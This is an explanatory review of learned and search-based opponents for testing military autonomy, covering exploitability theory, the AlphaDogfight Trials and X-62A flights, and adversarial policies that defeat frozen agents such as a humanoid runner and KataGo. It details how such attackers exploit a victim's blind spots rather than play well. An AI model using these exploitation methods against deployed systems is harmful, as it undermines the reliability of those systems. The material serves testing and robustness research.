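# Learned and search-based opponents for testing military autonomy

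## What is a learned opponent, and what is it for?

A learned opponent is a simulated enemy whose behaviour comes from training or search rather than a script written by people. Armed forces and their suppliers test autonomous systems such as drones and air defences largely in simulation, because live trials are expensive and dangerous and can cover only a few situations. In a test, exercise or wargame, the side that plays the enemy is called the red force, and the side being tested is called blue. The autonomous system whose performance is being measured is the system under test. Researchers now build red forces with reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, game solving and language models. A well-known early case was the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set AI pilots against one another in simulated air combat. It is still unclear whether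 such opponents capture the creativity of human adversaries or only find tricks that work against one system or inside one simulator.

An air defence simulation shows why people would want learned opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) simulated four weapons defending three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, against 50 kamikaze drones. At every step, the defender decides which drone each weapon should engage. Palmas compared a hand-written targeting rule with an agent that had learned to choose targets by trial and error. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 52.14% under the rule and 40.70% under the learned agent.

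The drones vary in speed, size, payload and route, but Palmas describes their behaviour as "pre-computed and non-adaptive". Their aim points are spread evenly across the target area, even though the 10-point zone is worth five times as much as another zone. A thinking enemy would presumably concentrate on the 10-point zone. It might put the largest charges on the smallest drones, whose positions the simulated sensors report least accurately. Or it might send cheap drones from alternating sides to keep the weapons turning back and forth, since the weapons were locked on a target only about two thirds of the time even when the learned agent controlled them. The 500 attacks can't show whether these tactics would work, because they include such combinations only by chance. The result is a fair comparison of two defenders under the same attacks, but it doesn't establish how badly either could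 do. Palmas leaves decoys and coordinated groups to future work.

Other swarm studies have the same gap. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), the ten attackers moved at random, weaved or flew a flanking arc, and they kept to these patterns whatever the defence did. The defence intercepted all ten in the representative run. *White paper* (2026), a perspective on moving civilian research into defence, argues that validation under nominal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active.

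An experiment in cyber defence hints at how a change of opponent can affect an autonomous system's performance. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested automated network defenders against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that they had never faced. Every defender's score dropped significantly, though the one with the best average kept its lead. The drop combines the effects of facing an unfamiliar attacker and facing one trained to win.

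US policy already goes beyond scripted opponents. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomous weapons, calls for confidence that these weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Test procedures lag behind the requirement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, directs testers to use simulation to explore failure states. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover a blue agent like Palmas's.

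### Scripts, policies and rewards

The usual simulated enemy is a computer-generated force, a software-driven aircraft, vehicle or unit that follows hand-written rules. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe how developers make one. Experts explain how they fight, an analyst turns the explanation into a conceptual model, and a programmer turns the model into a decision tree or a finite state machine (a set of modes, such as patrol and intercept, with conditions for switching between them). Knowledge can be lost at each handover. The resulting forces tend to be predictable, and Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, note that instructors in fighter-pilot simulators end up monitoring and steering them by hand. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes scripts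 as rigid and in constant need of manual updating, but says they can produce believable behaviour that follows doctrine. A tester can also read a script and know what the test contained, which is much harder with a neural network.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Palmas's hand-written targeting rule and the neural network that beat it are both policies. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole episode. In Palmas's simulation, the reward is zero except when a drone hits a zone, when it is the negative of the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. The agent trained for 80 million steps.

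Red can learn in the same way. In one task from *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms* (2018), 50 simulated fixed-wing aircraft learned to attack a base guarded by 20 quadcopters. The reward encouraged air combat and suicide attacks on the base. An extra term rewarded flying towards the enemy, which helped in the first phase of learning. A learned opponent doesn't follow a script, but its designers still shape its behaviour by choosing what to reward.

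Search is a broader approach that tries many candidates in the simulator and keeps those that score well. The candidates may be whole policies, as in the swarm study, or next moves, which tree search compares by simulating how the engagement might continue after each. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, though the two sides can also cycle through the same strategies without improving overall.

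### How a two-player game becomes a one-player problem

The standard mathematical description of such a contest is the two-player Markov game. Each state *s* describes everything that matters about the engagement at one moment. In each state, red chooses an action *a* and blue chooses an action *b*, each from its own set of actions. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a, b) then gives the probability that the next state is s′. Each side has a reward function and tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. The game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

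Learning in this game is awkward while both sides change, because a move that worked yesterday may fail against today's opponent. Testers can remove the difficulty by freezing blue. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the reduction. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the frozen blue policy picks action *b* in state *s*. Red picks *a*, blue's reply comes out of π, and the simulator computes what happens next. From red's side, the chance of landing in s′ is

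P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over every reply blue might make, each weighted by how often blue makes it. Blue's choices no longer appear on the left-hand side. They have become part of the environment, like wind or gravity, and red's rewards absorb them in the same way. What remains is a one-player problem, a Markov decision process, which ordinary reinforcement learning can attack with no special theory of opponents. (If blue has a memory, that memory belongs to the state too, and red may have to act without seeing it.)

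Red does not need access to blue's internal workings. Gleave and colleagues assume only that the attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and observe what it does. They justify keeping the victim fixed on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Unlimited practice is more realistic in a test laboratory than on a battlefield. An enemy who has not captured or copied the system gets far fewer attempts and loses equipment in each one. A learned opponent may therefore find a weakness that a real enemy would take years to discover, or would never discover.

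### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent. An invented example with two moves per side shows how this differs from playing well in general. Blue can guard the north or the south of a base, red can attack either, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The score is the damage to blue, which red tries to maximize and blue tries to minimize.

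| | Red attacks north | Red attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue guards north | 0 | 6 |
| Blue guards south | 3 | 0 |

If blue always guards the south, where it has most to lose, red's best response is to attack the north every time, for 3 points of damage. Blue can do better by choosing at random, guarding the south two times in three. An attack on the north then does 3 × 2/3 = 2 points of damage on average, and an attack on the south does 6 × 1/3 = 2. Red can secure the same average by attacking at random, choosing the north two times in three. These two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and the value of the game is 2 points.

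A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than the value of the game, which is 2 here. Always guarding the south has an exploitability of 3 − 2 = 1, always guarding the north has 6 − 2 = 4, and the equilibrium mix has zero.

If red is instead a script that always attacks the south, blue takes no damage by always guarding the south, but takes 2 points of damage on average with the equilibrium mix. Testing against this script therefore ranks an exploitable policy above one that no opponent can exploit.

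Nobody can compute an exact best response in a realistic game, because doing so requires a pass through the entire game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10^160 decision points. They instead freeze one player and train the other with search and reinforcement learning, which yields an approximate best response. Its true advantage over the frozen player is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could gain. This bound can be loose. Against a hold'em policy that always calls, one of the simplest possible opponents, their method recovered only 69% of the known exploitability. A red force may therefore fail to beat blue only because it has not learned enough.

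Matches between agents can be even more misleading. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and it lost 0.72 points a game to a near-equilibrium opponent. An exact best response would have won about 2.4 points a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a best response would win from a player choosing at random. But exploitability doesn't distinguish a fine chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit, which is arguably the more useful number for a weapons test.

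League tables and ratings also assume transitivity, meaning that policies can be ranked in a single order in which the higher beats the lower. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order. Gleave and colleagues found that transitivity failed in simulated robot football and sumo, which seem transitive because professionals reliably beat amateurs in the human sports. The red force that beats all the other red forces may therefore not be the hardest opponent for the particular blue force being tested.

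### Three purposes

A best response is the right opponent for some tests and a very bad choice for others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates tasks that are easy to confuse. Its notation covers any disturbance, from a gust of wind to a hostile aircraft. Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances, f(x) the resulting course of events in the simulator, and ψ the set of outcomes that count as safe.

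**Finding failures** means finding any *x* for which f(x) lies outside ψ. This definition doesn't involve probability, so red need not behave like a likely enemy. It may be reckless or bizarre, as long as some enemy could carry out the attack and the failure would also happen outside the simulator. A best response to the frozen blue system suits this purpose, but it may find only one failure. Failure-finding methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

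**Estimating performance against a likely enemy** requires realistic behaviour. The probability of failure is the share of failures when *x* is drawn from a distribution p(x), and p(x) has to describe what the enemy will actually do. In the example above, suppose intelligence officers believe that red attacks the south 80% of the time. If blue always guards the south, it loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. A best response by red would inflict 3. That is the correct worst case, but a report that gave it as the expected loss would overstate the loss fivefold.

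Corso and colleagues say that testers can build the probability model p(x) from expert knowledge or from data. This is reasonable for wind, but much less reliable for an adversary who will study the new system and change his habits because of it, since past data record how he fought older ones. A compromise is to look for the most likely failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains that adaptive stress testing does this by using reinforcement learning to search for the failures that a prescribed probability model rates as most probable. The method still needs the model, but uses it to rank failures rather than to predict how often they will occur.

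**Discovering new tactics** is arguably the use for which an opponent least needs to resemble present enemies. Gorton and colleagues suggest that tactics development could draw on the creativity of agents that explore new strategies with few restrictions. They still list it, along with pilot training and mission planning, among the uses that benefit from realistic, human-like behaviour, and they drop that requirement for applications such as uncrewed combat aircraft. Human likeness seems too strict a requirement when the aim is to find tactics no enemy has yet tried. Training red against a single frozen blue is a poor choice here, because a manoeuvre that beats one fixed program may be useless against any other opponent. It makes more sense for both sides to learn, as two competing teams did in a second task of the 2018 swarm study, or for red to face a varied set of defenders. The simulated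 aircraft, sensors and weapons still need to be realistic, since pilots cannot use a tactic that relies on a turn no airframe could survive.

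## What did the AlphaDogfight Trials show, and what happened in real aircraft?

The AlphaDogfight Trials are the best-known case of learned agents using a tactic that human pilots avoid. DARPA ran them in 2019 and 2020 as a low-risk first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to put such agents into real fighter aircraft. The simulated fights and the later flights are some of the best public evidence on how much of a learned agent's skill carries over from simulation to real aircraft.

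### The rules of the competition

Eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, had less than a year to build an agent that could dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range) (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena. It ran on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Each fight was between two simulated F-16s armed only with guns.

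The guns fired no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent simply by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the exact rule. The target had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the direction in which the nose was pointing. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

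D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate was therefore 1 at a range of 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. Inside 500 feet, the target took no damage. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, an artificial floor that pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Each agent received the exact position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft and could move its controls 50 times a second. For the match against a human, APL tried to reduce this advantage by giving the pilot a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's range, closing speed and relative altitude. The pilot still had to read these figures and turn them into hand movements.

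APL also built the opponents that the teams practised against. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of height and speed at set times. BUD FSM, a finite state machine, chose scripted responses according to the state of the fight. DeMay and colleagues compare it to a novice pilot, and the strongest opponent, AlphaMav0, to an expert. AlphaMav0 learned by playing against saved earlier versions of itself, facing the more skilled ones more often. Whenever it reached a required win rate, the software saved a new copy as a future opponent and continued training.

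*AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reported that all eight teams flew against five APL adversaries on the first day of the finals. These adversaries were partly familiar, because APL had given the teams adversary agents before the first trial and kept updating them. Lockheed's team had also chosen its final agent partly by playing it against a benchmark of five opponents. First-day scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with an enemy it had never met. The second day, when the teams' agents fought one another, tested this better.

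### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. Its agent, Falco, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against other computers. Falco then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights without Banger firing a shot.

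At the start of a fight, Falco turned straight at its opponent, fired on the way in and broke off at the last moment, sometimes passing within 100 feet. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the finals, explains that US training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. The simulation enforced neither limit, and both aircraft routinely broke them. The limits exist to prevent collisions in training, but getting this close is also dangerous in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues list only gun damage and the hard deck as ways to lose a fight, so an agent apparently could not lose by hitting wreckage.

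The design of Lockheed's agent shows how a reward can produce such a tactic. The agent switched between three separately trained policies. One earned reward for getting behind its opponent, the classic aim of a dogfight. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The competition's scoring also based damage on distance and aim, regardless of the side from which the attack came. Falco probably learned to charge for much the same reason.

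Still, Banger pointed out that peacetime rules build habits, and that the agent's charge exploited his reluctance to fly where he might hit something. An enemy at war would not have to follow those rules, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in combat. If Falco had been the red force in a test of human pilots, it would have exposed a real gap in their preparation. The trials could not show whether the attack would work as well with real bullets, imperfect aim and wreckage in the air.

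Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE for DARPA, warned in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about". He also said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that some behaviour in the fights had been peculiar.

### How much was skill?

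The best evidence of Falco's skill comes from its fights with other agents, since both sides had the same information and the same simulated gun. The gun's cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet but only about 17 feet across at 500 feet, so keeping a fast aircraft inside it takes great precision. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times. The slower rate forced Falco to plan a smooth path about three seconds ahead. When Falco and Lockheed's agent flew nose to nose, both did damage, but Falco kept its opponent in the cone longer. Heron had also trained Falco against a league of 102 agents, which Bell credits for its ability to handle unfamiliar opponents.

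The win over Banger is weaker evidence. Falco had beaten Lockheed's agent 16–4, yet that agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Since two agents that far apart both swept a top pilot, we can't learn much from the sweep about what set Falco apart. The two sweeps suggest advantages that both agents had, such as exact information and steady aim, though both may also have been better dogfighters than the human each faced. Five fights are also a small sample. An agent that wins 75% of its fights would win five in a row about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), assuming the fights are independent.

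Some of the setup clearly favoured the machine. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the event, call the perfect information unrealistic. The cone removed the need to decide when to fire, so Heron did not have to teach Falco to do that. It also removed the need to aim ahead of a moving target, a skill that human gunnery depends on. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that Bell himself said the format put the pilot at a disadvantage.

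Other parts of the setup favoured Banger. He made turns of up to 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, without the physical strain because he was sitting in an ordinary chair. He could also learn during the event, whereas the agents could not. After four defeats, he dropped his usual tactics and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible because earlier versions of Heron's agent had flown through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, though Heron had spent the run-up to the finals training the agent not to. Banger survived longer than before but still lost.

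In his last fight, the pilot targeted a plausible weakness that he had picked after watching earlier fights and losing four of his own, which is a small example of what a human red force can do. The attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained could play against a frozen victim any number of times. A learned opponent with the same access to Falco would have tested it far more thoroughly than five fights against a newcomer to the simulator did.

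Pope and colleagues report another reason to be careful with individual results. The same neural network's outputs differed by about a millionth when it ran on different graphics processors. Errors of this size, repeated 50 times per simulated second, sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so it cut off the extra decimal places in the agent's observations and actions. These errors needn't favour either side, so they aren't the hidden advantage that Javorsek feared. But they mean that some fights were decided by differences far too small for anyone to control in a real aircraft, so win rates over many slightly varied fights are more informative than any single duel.

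DARPA's first statement on the result was suitably modest, crediting the agent with beating a pilot "in this limited environment". By the following March, Javorsek was claiming more. His slides for a defence conference, Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, present it as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an enemy who has it. The result can't establish that, because it came from a one-on-one gun duel with no missiles, no wingmen and perfect information, including the enemy's position.

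### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small drones, then an L-39 training jet and finally an F-16. It skipped the small drones and went directly to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says this saved a year or more. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the aircraft. One developer was Shield AI, which had bought Heron the year before.

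The aircraft on these flights was real, but its enemies and weapons existed only in software. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a Lockheed Martin engineer says the agents sent their commands to the X-62A as if to a simulated model of it. This presumably made the move from simulation to flight easier than it would have been on an ordinary fighter, because engineers could adapt the aircraft to the software as well as the software to the aircraft. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not specify.

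Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which shows that engineers did not just move finished agents from the simulator to the aircraft without further changes. The count doesn't measure the gap between simulator and aircraft, because Kohler doesn't separate corrections to the agents' flying from new functions or safety code.

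The safety code included "safety trips", limits that kept the agent within an approved range of flight conditions, helped it avoid other aircraft and the ground, and restricted its use of weapons. A safety pilot on board could also switch the agent off. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The War Zone quoted an unnamed speaker in a video about the programme as saying that the test campaign involved no violations of the training rules.

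The AlphaDogfight agents had routinely broken these rules. Falco's closest passes were at about 100 feet, while the aircraft in the real fights came no closer than 2,000 feet. Under the 2020 scoring rule, an aircraft at 2,000 feet does damage at only 40% of the maximum rate. So the flights showed that a learned agent could manoeuvre safely near another fighter, but they did not test the tactic that won the competition in anything like its original form.

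There is also no public score for the dogfights in real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) and Kohler both announce the dogfights without saying who won. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that his company's AI pilot wins 99.9% of its engagements, but in his quoted remarks he doesn't say who the opponents were or whether the fights took place in the air. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot said that focusing on the dogfighting "misses the point", since the purpose was to begin testing autonomous AI in flight. That's a reasonable aim for a test programme, but the public accounts don't show whether the 5–0 result would hold up in real aircraft.

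The agents also kept their biggest advantage, perfect information. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the ACE flights and later became a DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that agents in DARPA's X-62A tests had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, says the aircraft's tests did not include "non-cooperative adversaries". The paper doesn't define the term, but the crewed F-16 presumably didn't count because its pilot was following a test plan, whereas a real enemy would try anything that might work.

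### Real sensors and longer range

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), covers fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Most of the difficulty at such distances is that each side knows only what its sensors and wingmen report, and the other side can hide from, jam or mislead them. DARPA's *AIR* web page lists real sensors, larger engagements, uncertainty about the enemy and deception among the challenges that researchers had "previously avoided". BAE Systems received a first-phase contract worth $4 million, according to European Security & Defence's *DARPA contracts BAE for AIR* (2024). By July 2026, DARPA had invested more than $132 million in the programme.

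Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School also continued their own experiments with the X-62A. In late 2025, a project called Have Remy tested whether an agent could evade a surface-to-air missile. The aircraft received a simulated missile warning and took evasive action without help from the pilot (Defense One, 2026). Lockheed had first trained dozens of agents in simplified scenarios with randomly varied conditions, a technique called domain randomisation, in the hope that agents able to handle many slightly inaccurate simulations could also handle real flight. The best agents then had to pass through increasingly realistic simulators before they flew.

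Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. It also says that engineers could recreate the agent's in-flight behavior in simulation, then correct and retest it within hours. The second claim may interest testers more, because if a failure in flight also appears in the simulator, they can study it there cheaply, and if it doesn't, they have learned where the simulator is wrong. But both claims come from the company that built the agents, and the tests used a signal in place of a real incoming missile.

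A later experiment improved on the ACE flights by replacing some of the simulated information with real measurements, so the agent had to act on what a sensor could detect. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, using a working sensor and a live target. The target was a T-38 training jet and the sensor was an infrared search-and-track pod, according to Air Data News' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-controlled fighter intercepts using live sensor data*. But an intercept only requires the aircraft to reach a good tactical position, which is much easier than beating a pilot who is manoeuvring, jamming and shooting back.

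AIR began test flights in 2026, using F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Engineers fitted them with the VENOM autonomy kit, which lets a pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. According to ExecutiveGov, the first airworthiness flights took place in June and the first autonomous control in July. On the flight that DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. Valpiani said that agents on these aircraft must work with the same sensors and the same limited knowledge as human pilots. He said every earlier test of AI combat autonomy by DARPA or the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really faces.

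The plan follows the training of a human fighter pilot, starting with dogfights, then moving to one-on-one fights at growing distances, and then to two-against-two and four-against-four fights. Electronic warfare and simulated missiles are added along the way. In August 2026, AIR's new manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that the programme was moving from single aircraft towards groups (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). The July flight had shown that an agent could control an operational F-16, but the fights against opponents who hide and deceive were still to come.

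## Can an opponent win without fighting well?

Falco beat the other agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials largely because it flew and aimed better. A learned opponent can also win while being bad at the task. Such an opponent, called an adversarial policy, trains against one frozen agent and learns to win by triggering that agent's errors rather than by playing well in general. The clearest experiments come from simulated sports and the board game Go, where it is easy to check how well the winner plays.

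### The blocker that lies down

In one game that Gleave and colleagues studied, two simulated humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by stopping it. The runner had trained through self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with a reward only at the end of each episode. The new blocker's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

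The new blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of episodes, while the normal blocker, which had learned to stand in the way, won 47%.

To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blind runner beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time, but against the normal blocker its losses rose from 47% to 78%. So the fallen blocker won through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of episodes, and the pose worked because training had fitted it to this runner.

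The method was less effective when the rules limited what the attacker could do. In simulated sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes.

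### Training an attacker against KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so this kind of failure may be limited to weak agents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

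For any position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo combines these outputs with tree search, and it plays better when it examines more positions, called visits, before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond about 128 visits.

The attacker learns through a procedure called victim-play. It starts as a small network with random settings and plays whole games against a frozen KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. A new attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so training starts with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the attacker wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later version. Once it can beat the final network, the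 training procedure gradually increases KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The attacker can obtain the output of KataGo's network for any position but has no access to the network's internal settings.

The attacker also uses tree search, with one important change. An ordinary search starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down a tree of possible moves. At a position *x*, it follows the move that leads to the position *c* with the highest score:

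score(c) = V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions explored beyond *c*. p(c) is the probability that the network gives to the move, N counts the positions explored from a given point onwards, and α sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves with good results so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as N(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it models the opponent as choosing moves by the same method.

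That assumption would be wrong here, because KataGo and its attacker play very differently. In adversarial tree search, the attacker still uses the formula on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it draws a move from the frozen KataGo network. This again reduces the game to a one-player problem, now inside the search tree. V and N count only positions where it is the attacker's turn or the game is over. When the search ends, the attacker picks a move at random, favoring the moves it explored most.

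The network's raw output reflects how KataGo plays without search, so the attacker underestimates KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. The version that uses only the raw output was good enough for most purposes.

### A scoring quirk and a blind spot

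Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on a V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, which was 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to stop playing too early.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise dominated. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the computer scored the game. Under the rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the attacker's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86 after the attacker's next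 move.

When people play Go, they normally agree on which stones are beyond saving and remove them before counting, so KataGo would presumably have won most of these games under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules used here, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. So KataGo did make an error under those rules, but it matters little in Go as people play it. A red force could win a simulated battle in a similar way if the scoring counted a crippled vehicle as still holding ground.

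The exploit stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move. With a simple patch that forbade passing while the result could still change, KataGo beat the attacker in all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

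Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker exposed a much deeper problem. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it. In one typical game, KataGo could have saved its stones as late as move 189, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

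This cyclic attack took 2,223 V100 days of training, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo also chose a losing move in each of five positions taken from games it had lost, even with a billion visits per position to find a saving move.

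Yet both attackers play Go badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both. A bot running the cyclic attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned roughly a beginner's rank. Beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats beginners, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues treat this non-transitivity as a sign that an attacker is exploiting a specific weakness. An attacker that had beaten KataGo by becoming a stronger player would have beaten the novice too.

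Testers of military systems could use the same check. If red beats the system under test but loses to a simple scripted defender that the system beats easily, red has probably found an exploit. They would need other evidence to determine whether the exploit is real. The passing attacker and the cyclic attacker both lose to novices, but only the passing attacker depended on a scoring rule.

### What happened when people tried to fix it

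KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100 days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

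Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up with three defences. The first was Wu's, after it had run for longer. The second was iterated adversarial training, in which attacker and defender take turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The results below give the compute used to train the attackers as a share of that used to train the defended program, including the compute for any earlier attacker they started from.

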